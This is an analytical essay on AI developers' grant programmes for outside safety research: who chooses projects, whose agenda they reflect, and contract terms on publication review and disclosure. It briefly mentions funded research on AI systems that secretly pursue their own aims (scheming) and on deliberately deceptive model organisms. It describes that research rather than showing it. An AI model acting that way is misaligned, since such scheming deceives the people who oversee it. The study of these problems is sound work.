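The open competition consisted of three calls, issued in November and December 2024. The AI Safety Fund's request for proposals on cybersecurity (*RFP*, 2024) and the biosecurity call each offered roughly $350,000 to $600,000 a project. The call on AI agents had a limit of $500,000. "Grant evaluators" would judge proposals on eight criteria, including feasibility, ethics and equity. None of the criteria concerned the donors' interests directly. The impact criterion came closest, because it covered how easily others could put the results into practice, which developers' staff would be well placed to judge.

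All three calls promised that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would "not preclude" a proposal from winning. Most developers' programmes don't offer this much in writing. The promise is still fairly weak, because a fund could keep it while scoring critics slightly lower than everyone else, and in a competition that funds one proposal in ten, a slightly lower score is usually enough to lose.

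None of the fund's calls or announcements names a reviewer. The calls link to a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement, and applicants had to confirm before applying that they could sign the agreement. But the calls mention the policy only as a condition that applicants must meet, and do not explain when a reviewer has to step aside. The fund may also have had written rules for reviewers, since the footers of the cybersecurity and biosecurity calls carry the title of a May 2024 draft of its "terms of reference" for technical review, apparently left over from a template.

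The fund also asked applicants whether it could show strong applications to other potential funders. It did not specify in its calls whether developers' staff would see these applications.

Meridian then ran out of money, and the fund lost its independent administrator. The Forum dates the closure announcement to June 2025, but Meridian's own notice is from 12 May. In it, the Meridian Institute (2025) blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the poor funding environment for American non-profits, and said it hoped to finish winding down by the end of September. These reasons were unrelated to AI, and Meridian gave no indication that the AI companies had pushed it out.

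The Frontier Model Forum took over as administrator of the AI Safety Fund. The fund could have looked for another independent administrator, such as Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps to administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. In its notice of the transfer, the fund recommended the Forum for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. Six months earlier, the fund had assured applicants that it was independent of those developers.

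According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of its member companies sit on the board that oversees it, and the members' fees pay for it. The Forum's staff may run the fund fairly and may know the field better than a general consultancy did. But they answer to the companies whose models many of the grantees test, whereas Meridian's staff answered to their own board.

It isn't clear who chose the second round of winners. The deadlines for proposals were 20 and 31 January 2025, more than three months before Meridian's notice, and the Frontier Model Forum announced the 11 winners on 11 December. Meridian's evaluators may have finished scoring before the transfer, in which case the Forum only published the results, or Forum staff may have scored the proposals themselves or revised an earlier list. The Forum wrote only that the winners had come through "a rigorous review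 process". If company employees read the proposals, they could have known about some of the ideas almost 11 months before the public did.

The winners include two projects whose results could embarrass a donor, which gives some reason to think that the donors did not screen out such research. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, won a grant to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. SecureBio will test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. However, the developers already study both problems, so they may be comfortable with this kind of criticism. A better test would compare the winners with the 90 or so losing proposals, but the fund has not published those.

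The Forum plans to spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security. It has not said how much is left or how it will choose projects. If a project is narrow enough, only a handful of teams can do it, so whoever decides what counts as a bottleneck will largely decide who gets the grant. A narrow scope also has an advantage, because a small budget could achieve little if the Forum spread it over many subjects.

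### Other funds

OpenAI has used its own staff more directly, for example on the panel that reviews its teen-development proposals. It ran the Superalignment Fast Grants without an outside administrator, so its staff presumably chose those winners too. Applicants to these programmes at least know whom they are dealing with, which was harder for applicants to the AI Safety Fund to work out.

The Alignment Project is further from its corporate donors, but OpenAI's assurance that its money did not influence the selection covers only OpenAI's own contribution. The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* for the 2025 round describes two stages. Reviewers first choose a shortlist from brief proposals. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their plans with an assigned expert, and a panel independent of those experts assesses the results.

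The same guidance also allows each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already members, so they had the right to score proposals, whether or not they used it. The guidance doesn't specify how much weight their scores would carry. That may depend on who pays for each project. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract from the British government department that houses the institute, applies only to projects the department funds. Other coalition members may issue their own contracts with different terms. If Anthropic can pay for particular projects under its own contract, its opinion probably matters most for those.

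The Alignment Project has published the names of some of its advisers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln as members of the expert board that leads it. Outsiders can therefore look for conflicts of interest. Kolter, for example, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. That doesn't show that he favoured anyone, and it may be hard to find a leading researcher in this field with no company ties. But outsiders couldn't check the AI Safety Fund's evaluators for such conflicts.

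### When tobacco executives chose the projects

Nobody has published a comparison of AI safety projects chosen by company staff with projects chosen by independent reviewers. The closest direct test comes from the tobacco industry. In 1988, under pressure over second-hand smoke, three American tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research. Tobacco Tactics' *Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR)* lists them as Lorillard, Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds. The center was separate from the industry's main research council, and its stated mission was to fund objective, high-quality research on indoor air.

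The Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies funded, awarded money in two ways. A group of scientists reviewed some proposals, and the center called these projects "peer-reviewed". Tobacco executives awarded money to other projects directly, and the center called these "special-reviewed". *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) compared the two groups by whether the projects concerned second-hand smoke, whether they supported the industry's position that such smoke was harmless, and whether the industry later cited them when arguing against restrictions on smoking in public places.

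The executives' projects were more likely to meet all three descriptions. Barnes and Bero concluded that the industry was using the direct route to produce evidence for legislatures and courts. Most studies of industry funding compare company-funded research with research that others paid for, so they can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of who chose the projects. Here the same companies paid for both groups of projects through the same body, and the research still differed according to who chose it.

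The comparison is limited because the companies did not allocate projects to the two routes at random, and executives may have chosen the direct route for some work because they already planned to use it in court. The study therefore shows what executives chose when no scientist could overrule them, but not what happens when two company employees sit on a panel with five independent scientists, which is closer to what an AI developer is likely to arrange.

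Barnes and Bero also could not separate the effect of choosing projects from the effect of shaping the research, which the tobacco industry sometimes did. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reports that RJ Reynolds was heavily involved in designing and carrying out a large study of people's exposure to second-hand smoke, and that the published results never clearly disclosed this. If the executives' projects involved similar help, some of the difference came from what the companies did after choosing them.

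The peer reviewers may not have been very independent either. Essential Action, a campaign group hostile to Philip Morris, looked at the reviewers for the research programme that the company started in 2000, after the center had closed. It claimed that over half had received money from the center in the previous decade, and that many had reviewed proposals for it. Although the claim concerns the later programme, the overlap suggests that the center drew some of its reviewers from scientists it also funded. If so, an independent panel might have differed from the executives by more than Barnes and Bero found.

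Peer review did not make the rest of the center's research harmless, in their view. They suggested that the industry may have paid for the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and good publicity, and to draw attention from second-hand smoke to other indoor pollutants. This inference about motive is harder to prove than the differences between the two groups, but it fits the founders' purpose for the center, which was partly to widen interest beyond what they called the "misplaced emphasis" on second-hand smoke. The scientists on the panel could reject a bad study of dust or mould, but they could fund a good study of second-hand smoke only if somebody proposed one, and the companies had set up the center to encourage proposals about other things.

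## Research priorities set by the donor

A donor that writes the call for proposals can decide which questions researchers study without controlling the answers. Suppose a company pays a university to find out whether its chatbot recognises teenagers' slang for self-harm. The researchers may find that it misses half the messages and be free to publish that result. But the grant doesn't fund research on whether long conversations with the chatbot make lonely teenagers lonelier.

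*The Science for Profit Model* lists setting research priorities among the strategies corporations use to influence science. The research can use sound methods, but its focus guarantees results that are "safe" for the company. Tobacco companies' support for basic cancer science is a well-known example.

A donor can set the research agenda by choosing which work to fund or by steering the work it funds. In either case, readers can't tell from the published papers which questions nobody asked. The donor's list of priorities is a better place to look for them.

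### What developers ask for

OpenAI launched the Superalignment Fast Grants because it thought AI far more capable than humans could arrive within ten years. The first three topics on its list were weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability and scalable oversight. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of what happens when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, as humans would have to do with such AI. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, and might one day produce a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. At least three of the people OpenAI credited with the announcement, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, also co-wrote its 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. They may have put the topic first because they understood it best or because it was their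 own, and probably for both reasons.

The AI Safety Fund's three calls of late 2024 list 15 topics. Four of the six in the biosecurity call concern whether a model could help someone develop, obtain or conceal a biological weapon. The other two are removing dangerous knowledge from models and making open-weight models harder to modify for harmful purposes. The cybersecurity call covers forecasts, tests of how well models attack computer systems, tests of whether models can trick people, as in phishing, and "uplift studies", which compare people doing a task with and without AI. The call on AI agents covers ways to identify agents, detect tampering, spot unexpected behaviour, keep humans in control and authenticate AI-generated media.

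The fund recommended reading for most of these topics, including papers by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also recommended a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that argues for risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools. The fund mostly wanted to pay for evaluations, so it was at least willing to point applicants to a different approach.

OpenAI gave a broader list for its 2026 Safety Fellowship: safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, mitigations that work at scale, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of agents, and severe kinds of misuse. All three programmes include testing and overseeing models.

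Public and philanthropic funders have their own lists of research priorities. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), which the University of Worcester posted for its researchers, probably comes from a British government grant programme. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on AI governance. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, gives about $5 million a year in AI safety grants and has published requests for particular kinds of project. The table compares topics from these lists with the developers' programmes.

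| Topic on a public or philanthropic list | Listed by | In the developers' programmes? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | Open Philanthropy | Yes, in all three |
| Identifiers and activity logs for AI agents | *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* | Yes, AI Safety Fund |
| Collusion between AI agents | *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* | Not listed, but the AI Safety Fund later paid for two projects on groups of agents |
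| Forecasting AI capabilities and risks | Foresight Institute | AI Safety Fund, for cybersecurity only |
| Protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft | Open Philanthropy | Not listed |
| Safety and security standards for developers | Open Philanthropy | Not listed |
| Governing AI through access to computing power | Open Philanthropy | Not listed |
| Governance tools that are institutional as well as technical | *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* | Not listed, and the AI Safety Fund accepted only technical projects |

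The British list and the AI Safety Fund's call, published two months apart, overlap closely on agents. Both cite work by Chan and colleagues when they discuss agent identifiers. The bottom four rows mostly concern what developers should do or how governments could control them.

Part of that gap arises because Open Philanthropy invited governance research and technical research in separate calls, while the developers' programmes were mostly technical. Its technical call, *Request for Proposals*, opens with the risk that AI systems could pursue goals their makers did not intend, much the same concern that motivated the Fast Grants. When donors want the same research whether or not they have a product to sell, commercial interest is a poor explanation for their choice.

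### What the calls leave out

None of the developers' calls listed research on how AI companies behave, such as whether they follow their own safety policies. There is an innocent reason for this, since few people would trust a study of OpenAI's conduct that OpenAI had paid for, and regulators, courts and journalists are better placed to investigate it. OpenAI does pay for policy research, but the projects described in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) are about how society should adapt to AI, and none of them examines the companies building it. The winners of OpenAI's August grants included the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, for joint work on how AI disrupts the American workforce, and the Progressive Policy Institute, for a new system of benefits.

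The calls also leave out the question of whether anyone should build the most powerful AI systems at all. The Fast Grants offered money for making such systems safe, on the expectation that they would probably arrive. That focus is reasonable for a researcher who thinks someone will build them anyway, and a grant for laboratory experiments could hardly settle whether anyone should. Open Philanthropy's technical call starts from a similar expectation, so the omission is not unique to industry.

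It is harder to say whether the calls neglect harms from products already in use. The AI Safety Fund required projects to study deployed models, or in biosecurity their applications and related tools. But most of its topics concern what a model could do for an attacker in a test, and only a few concern what happens once people use it. It also limited projects to one year, which rules out following users for long. Testing for dangerous abilities has practical advantages, since researchers can do it without reading anyone's private conversations and before anybody gets hurt.

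### What the companies' own researchers publish

If developers used grants to fill gaps in their own research, their calls for proposals would concentrate on subjects their staff rarely publish on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) can be used to check this for the early programmes. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted into 11 categories based on their titles and abstracts. The papers came from the companies' websites and a preprint server, where a paper counted only if its first author worked for one of the three companies.

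Thirty-one papers were about better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, 10 were about robustness, and 9 were about safety evaluations. The other seven categories had 11 papers in total, with none on risks from interactions between AI systems and none on "control", which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it has harmful goals.

Delaney and colleagues put research on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation in their human feedback category, so the first three topics on the Fast Grants list belong to the two largest categories, which hold 50 of the 80 papers. OpenAI was therefore mostly asking outsiders to join research that companies were already doing. The AI Safety Fund moved further from the companies' existing research. Its biosecurity call included removing dangerous knowledge from models, a topic on which the companies had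 published two papers. Two of the 11 winners that the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2025, the Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto, are studying groups of interacting agents.

Delaney and colleagues also considered how a topic's effects on reputation, regulation and the usefulness of products might lead companies to avoid it. One neglected topic was "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study these traits. This research could alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. If a company already knew how its products could be unsafe, a court might also more readily find it negligent. The same worry about liability could discourage a donor from funding outside research on the topic, especially if the researchers have to report to the donor.

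Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design. This looks too pessimistic for interactions, since Google DeepMind helped launch the $10 million call on that subject in June 2026. They had seen signs of this interest. Their search missed related Google DeepMind papers, and they noted that senior staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, later a partner in the call. A company's publications can therefore be a poor guide to what it will pay others to study. The map also leaves out unpublished research and is more than two years old.

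Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked more directly at harms in deployed products. They gathered 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half a paper.

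Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "addictive". These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and the team concluded that companies "severely neglect" deployment risks. They attributed this to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that gives more weight to unlikely catastrophes than to present harms. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives a more detailed picture.

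| Subject of the keywords | University papers | Share of all university papers | Company papers | Share of all company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behaviour (such as persuasion and addiction) | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
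| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Companies published proportionally twice as much on accuracy as universities did, which fits the view that companies prefer research that improves the product. They published much less on misinformation. But universities published about as little as companies on persuasion and addiction, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Corporate incentives can't be the whole reason for this gap. Strauss and colleagues argue that university researchers may avoid the subject because companies hold the data, but their paper counts don't test this.

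The keywords are also imprecise. A paper on helping clinicians write notes would count under medicine even if it had nothing to do with risk, and Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers as safety research. A study of emotional dependence would count under behaviour only if its title or abstract used one of the keywords, and OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* has none in its title.

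The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the study by Strauss and colleagues. The McGovern Foundation also contributes to the AI Safety Fund. Strauss and colleagues work for a project on AI disclosure and recommend more disclosure. These ties don't make the recommendation wrong, but philanthropists, like companies, can set research agendas.

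### Evidence from other industries

Neither study examined grants, so neither can show whether a developer's money changes what outsiders study. Researchers have looked at this question for longer in other industries. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched three databases for studies published up to September 2017 and found 36 on industry's effect on the choice of topic. They excluded studies only about its effect on methods or results.

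Nineteen of the 36 studies compared research topics by funder and showed that industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities it can sell. Drug companies preferred research on drugs and devices, and food companies preferred research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, over research on whole diets. Another seven studies used internal documents from companies, including tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining firms. These documents are the strongest evidence of intent because they describe companies' plans to build research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits.

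The last ten studies relied on surveys and interviews with researchers. Industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied, commercial research, according to *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), the University of Sydney's account of the review by its own researchers. Researchers disagreed about how much say industry should have, and their opinions tended to correlate with whether they accepted its money. This could be because funding changes opinions or because people who distrust industry don't apply for it.

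A study of food companies' grants suggests how large the skew can be. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Both contribute to obesity, so a company could pay for accurate research on exercise and still mislead the public about which matters more. But according to the University of Sydney, only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre disclosed enough detail for the analysis, and two companies may not represent the industry. Critics have described a similar skew in social media research.

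Studies disagree about whether companies distort university research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some that found no significant skew. It also points out that most of the studies on both sides depend on interviews, surveys or case studies, and that researchers may not notice outside influences on their choice of topic. The comparisons of topics avoid this problem, but they can't show whether funding changed what researchers studied, because a company might have funded people who already studied exercise.

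### The dispute over OpenAI's mental-health grants

Critics of OpenAI's mental-health programme, which offered awards of up to $100,000, objected mainly to how little the company provided. Matias and Epps published their article on "grantwashing" on 18 December 2025, the day before applications closed. They used the word to describe a company spending a token amount on research while withholding what the research needs to succeed.

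Most of the nine example topics OpenAI gave would help the company improve its chatbot's replies. The nine include how people in different cultures express distress, whether safeguards cope with slang, how a chatbot should talk to teenagers, how it can support people who are grieving, and what people with experience of mental illness find safe, supportive or harmful in a chatbot. None concerns how often chatbots contribute to a crisis, or whether heavy use makes people worse. However, OpenAI invited research on both risks and benefits, and said applicants could propose other topics.

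The size of the awards suited questions like these. Suppose a chatbot pushed one regular user in 1,000 into a crisis each year. A study that followed 500 users for a year would have a 61% chance of seeing no cases. But a team could test whether the chatbot recognizes slang for suicide by sending it a few hundred messages, which costs very little. Matias and Epps compared the largest award with the median health grant and argued that research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients and support for people at risk. They were right about research on how often harm happens, but they went too far when they wrote that such underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results, because a small test of a chatbot's safeguards can give a clear answer.

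Matias and Epps have a stronger complaint about data. In the same illustration, records from a million regular users would contain about 1,000 crises, and only OpenAI has records on that scale. They wrote that OpenAI's researchers had reportedly found ways to identify users who might be in distress, and that a well-designed programme could give scientists access while protecting privacy. OpenAI's call doesn't mention access to usage records. The company has good reasons for caution, since these are some of the most private conversations people have and the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide gave it a legal reason to keep them private. European regulators had not yet decided whether the Digital Services Act would oblige OpenAI to share data with researchers.

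Matias and Epps compared the programme with one from 2019, when Meta gave $50,000 each to six scientists studying safety and well-being on Instagram. They cited a Washington court's ruling that Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to change their work to limit Meta's liability. The Meta case shows that a company can run a grant programme while interfering with its own science, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so. As an alternative, Matias and Epps proposed that AI companies spend 3–5% of their research budgets on independent safety science, the share that the Human Genome Project set aside for ethical, legal and social questions in 1990. They accepted that nobody yet knows whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

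OpenAI does not seem to have answered the article publicly. In an update on 28 January 2026, it said it had notified the winners and was exploring ways to expand the work, but it did not name the winners or mention the criticism. No grantee seems to have replied either, and outsiders can't easily ask them without a list of winners.

OpenAI's next call, in September 2026, looks different. It invited studies of how teenagers' patterns of use relate to their development, and of whether outcomes vary with the time they spend. These questions concern harm as well as better replies, and the larger awards could pay for serious studies of them. The company may have been responding to critics, regulators or its own researchers. But it still offered no usage records, and it told applicants to show that they could recruit their own participants.

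### Should developers choose the questions?

Developers can defend their priorities by arguing that they know which problems are urgent, because their staff see models before release and learn how people misuse them afterwards. This defence is fairly strong for dangerous abilities, since public and philanthropic funders chose many of the same topics. But the overlap also suggests that inside knowledge made little difference to the developers' lists. Inside knowledge should matter most for questions about products in use, because only the companies can see how millions of people use them. The mental-health call, which concerned such questions, gave researchers topics but not the evidence behind them.

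A second defence is that money for a neglected topic adds to science without taking anything away from other work. Whether this is true depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. The grants for research on interacting agents went to a subject where Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers, so they probably added something. The Fast Grants supported subjects that were already popular with companies, but OpenAI also looked for newcomers, who add to the field without leaving another part of it. Delaney and colleagues also thought that universities were well suited to interpretability, which doesn't require the largest models. But if an established researcher gives up a study of chatbot users for an interpretability grant, the field loses that study.

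Even grants that only add research can change the impression the literature gives. A regulator who reads 20 good papers on improving a chatbot's replies and two on whether it harms people will know much more about the first subject, and may think it is more important.

Other funders can correct this by paying for the missing studies. The National Institute of Mental Health, for example, doesn't need OpenAI's permission to study teenagers who use chatbots. But money alone won't give researchers access to companies' usage records. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access, in which verified academics could see limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. Companies would need some legal protection, because their records could contain evidence against them. A developer would still choose what to fund under this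 system, but it would no longer decide alone which questions about its products outsiders could answer.

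## Publication review, confidentiality and intellectual property

A researcher who chooses her own question may still need her donor's permission to publish an answer that embarrasses the donor, depending on the contract that she or her university signed. Some clauses let the donor comment on a manuscript, delay it or block it. Others keep the funding secret, or set out who owns the results, who may use them and who may advertise the connection between donor and researcher. Most of these clauses have a legitimate use, so their exact wording often matters more than their presence.

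Few contracts between technology companies and academics are public. One exception is Facebook's *Research Data Agreement*, which Gary King and Nate Persily negotiated for Social Science One, a body that helps academics get access to Facebook's data. The agreement governs access to data rather than funding, but it covers most of the same issues as a sponsored research agreement.

### Rights to comment, delay and block

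A right to comment lets the donor read a manuscript before publication and suggest changes, which the researcher may ignore. This can improve a paper. If a team reports that a chatbot failed a safety test, for example, the company may point out that the team tested a version withdrawn months earlier. The donor also gets time to fix the fault or prepare a reply for the press before the paper is published.

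A right to delay lets the donor hold a paper back for a fixed number of days. The usual reason is patents. In Europe, inventors who publish before applying for a patent generally can't get one, although American law gives them a year after publication to apply. Under guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, a delay of 30 to 60 days is reasonable. Security is another good reason, because a company needs time to fix a flaw before a paper explains how to exploit it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days.

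Short delays do more harm in AI research than in medicine because AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines. Suppose a team finishes a paper on 10 January for a conference with a 28 January deadline, and the next suitable deadline is 15 May. A 30-day review would end on 9 February, so the team would have to wait until May to submit. It could post the paper online as soon as the review ended, so the public would get it only 30 days late. But a student on the team applying for jobs that spring would have one fewer conference paper to show.

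Facebook's agreement required researchers to send it drafts at least 30 days before publication, "solely to identify" confidential information or personal data they needed to remove, after which they had the right to publish. A version for researchers with grants, also on Social Science One's website, has the same review clause. King and Persily explained in *Research Data Agreement* that Facebook had given up any right to approve papers, a concession they called critical to the project's independence and rare for a company to make. They also promised that members of Social Science One's commission would report publicly if Facebook abused the privacy review.

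The scope of the review depended on the definition of confidential information, which was broad. It covered any non-public information that researchers obtained about Facebook's products, policies or practices, if Facebook designated it confidential in writing. Facebook could therefore have designated a fact about how it ranked posts as confidential and insisted that researchers remove it, even if their argument depended on it. However, the restriction did not apply to facts that were already public, that researchers had known beforehand or that they had worked out independently.

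Social Science One's call for proposals for one Facebook dataset promised that the company would have "no right to pre-publication review of academic results". The contract's requirement to send Facebook a draft is compatible with that promise if "review" means judging the findings, but applicants who read only the call may not have expected it.

*How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) did not use Facebook's special dataset for researchers, partly for this reason. The team said it wanted to work with data available to everyone, and that Facebook had not given it adequate assurances that it could use the dataset without restrictions on research and publication.

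A right to block lets the donor stop publication altogether. A well-known case in medicine began in 1987, when Flint Laboratories, the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid, agreed to pay $250,000 for a study by Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco. The contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. Dong tested Synthroid and three competing versions of the drug, giving each in turn to 22 women with underactive thyroids. By 1990 she had found the four equivalent.

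Boots, which had taken over Flint, attacked Dong's methods. The medical journal JAMA nonetheless accepted her paper and planned to print it in January 1995. Boots threatened legal action, the university would not defend the researchers, and Dong withdrew the paper. Company scientists then published their own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion. JAMA finally printed Dong's paper in April 1997, after The Wall Street Journal had exposed the dispute and the company had stopped opposing publication. Dong and her colleagues estimated that replacing Synthroid with the other versions could save $356 million a year in the United States, so one year's delay may have cost more than 1,000 times what the company paid for the study.

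There seems to be no good reason to let a donor block a whole paper. Privacy, security and dangerous details can justify removing part of one. For example, if a team found that a model helps people grow a dangerous virus, the donor could reasonably ask the team to publish how much the model helped but leave out the steps it helped with. But a company that can decide for itself what counts as dangerous has something close to a right to block the paper, because the details it wants to remove may be the evidence for the finding.

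### Secrecy, ownership and publicity

A clause that keeps the funding confidential stops researchers from naming their donor. A company may have a temporary reason for this, such as not wanting competitors to learn what kind of model it is about to release. But readers who don't know who paid for a study can't take the donor's possible influence into account, and they may mistake the researchers for independent critics or referees. Once the research is public, this clause is the hardest of these to justify.

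If the donor owns the data, researchers may be able to publish their conclusions but not share the evidence for them. Donor ownership makes sense for data that came from the donor, such as records of its customers' conversations, but is harder to justify for data the researchers collected themselves.

A licence lets a donor use work it doesn't own. Researchers who signed Facebook's agreement gave it a non-exclusive licence to use their results for any lawful purpose. They had to release their own copyrighted work from the project under open licences. They also agreed not to patent inventions that came from access to Facebook's confidential information, and not to enforce patents from the project against Facebook. King and Persily warned that the agreement contained "a few unusually restrictive provisions" and encouraged researchers to discuss the patent rule with their employers, although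 they expected few patentable inventions. They said the rule kept results available to other scientists and stopped researchers from using Facebook's data to get patents that could restrict Facebook's business.

The agreement also required researchers to tell Facebook before accepting other funding for the project, and to disclose current or proposed work with Facebook's competitors. Facebook would then discuss its concerns with them. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but the researchers would keep the right to publish under the review clause.

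Publicity clauses set out who may mention the relationship and how. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), OpenAI may use a participant's name, project title and a brief description of the work in its promotional materials. Participants may use OpenAI's name only to mention that they won an award, unless it approves another use in writing. Read literally, this would require a winner who found a flaw in ChatGPT to ask permission before naming OpenAI. However, companies commonly protect their trademarks in this way, and OpenAI probably did not mean to stop anyone from naming its products in a paper. Facebook's agreement was more even-handed. Neither side could use the other's name for promotion without approval, but each could make factual statements about the relationship if it let the other check them first.

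### What developers have published about their terms

OpenAI's Fast Grants had some of the loosest published terms. OpenAI expected grantees to make their results public and told universities that its money would generally be a "gift", which usually gives a donor no contractual right to review papers. Some universities would hesitate to call these grants pure gifts, because OpenAI also wanted regular updates and a final write-up, and planned to pay some longer grants in yearly instalments after a light review.

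Other recipients had less protection. OpenAI linked to a template grant agreement from 2023, but described it only as an illustration and offered to negotiate different terms, particularly with universities. Universities have lawyers who routinely negotiate such agreements, but an independent researcher or a small non-profit would probably have signed something close to the template.

The terms for OpenAI's cybersecurity grants do not give OpenAI a right to review, delay or block publication. OpenAI wrote that the programme was for research intended for public release. Applicants keep all intellectual property in their proposals, but the terms do not settle who owns the results. OpenAI can remove a participant if it decides that their involvement exposes anyone to a "risk of liability or harm". It could sensibly use this power on a team about to publish working attack code, but the wording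 could also cover a team whose findings might help someone sue OpenAI.

| Programme | What outsiders can read about the contract |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Fast Grants | A template from 2023, open to negotiation |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity grants | The full terms that applicants accept |
| OpenAI's teen-development grants | A notice that winners may have to sign an agreement, without its terms |
| AI Safety Fund | A template grant agreement |
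| Alignment Project | The British government's standard contract, for the projects it funds |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Stipend, length and computing budget, but apparently not the contract |

Even a published template does not show which clauses a particular grantee agreed to. Agreements for access to models are even harder to find, although researchers sometimes describe their terms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did so in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. OpenAI had a good reason to check for secrets, but a right of approval can also be used to seek other changes. Because METR disclosed the condition, readers can take it into account,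 though they cannot tell whether OpenAI used it to change anything else.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed donor

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, launched FrontierMath, a test of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the public learned on the same day that OpenAI had paid for the test.

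FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but governments and researchers use such tests to judge how fast AI is advancing. It is one of the few cases in which a researcher has described a developer's contract in some detail. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was holding back for independent testing. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

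Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI therefore decided when the public would find out, and for about six weeks people assumed the test was independent. OpenAI may simply have been protecting plans for an unreleased model.

Many of the mathematicians did not know either. Someone who had worked on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and kept their problems off shared online editors to prevent leaks, without learning that OpenAI would receive them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had specifically barred Epoch AI from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch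 AI should have negotiated harder.

The contract was only partly to blame for what contributors weren't told. It kept OpenAI's name secret, but Epoch AI later wrote that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu acknowledged that it had told some of them and not others. Because of this poor communication, many didn't know that an AI developer was involved. Some might have refused to take part if they had known, but OpenAI already owned the problems by the time they found out.

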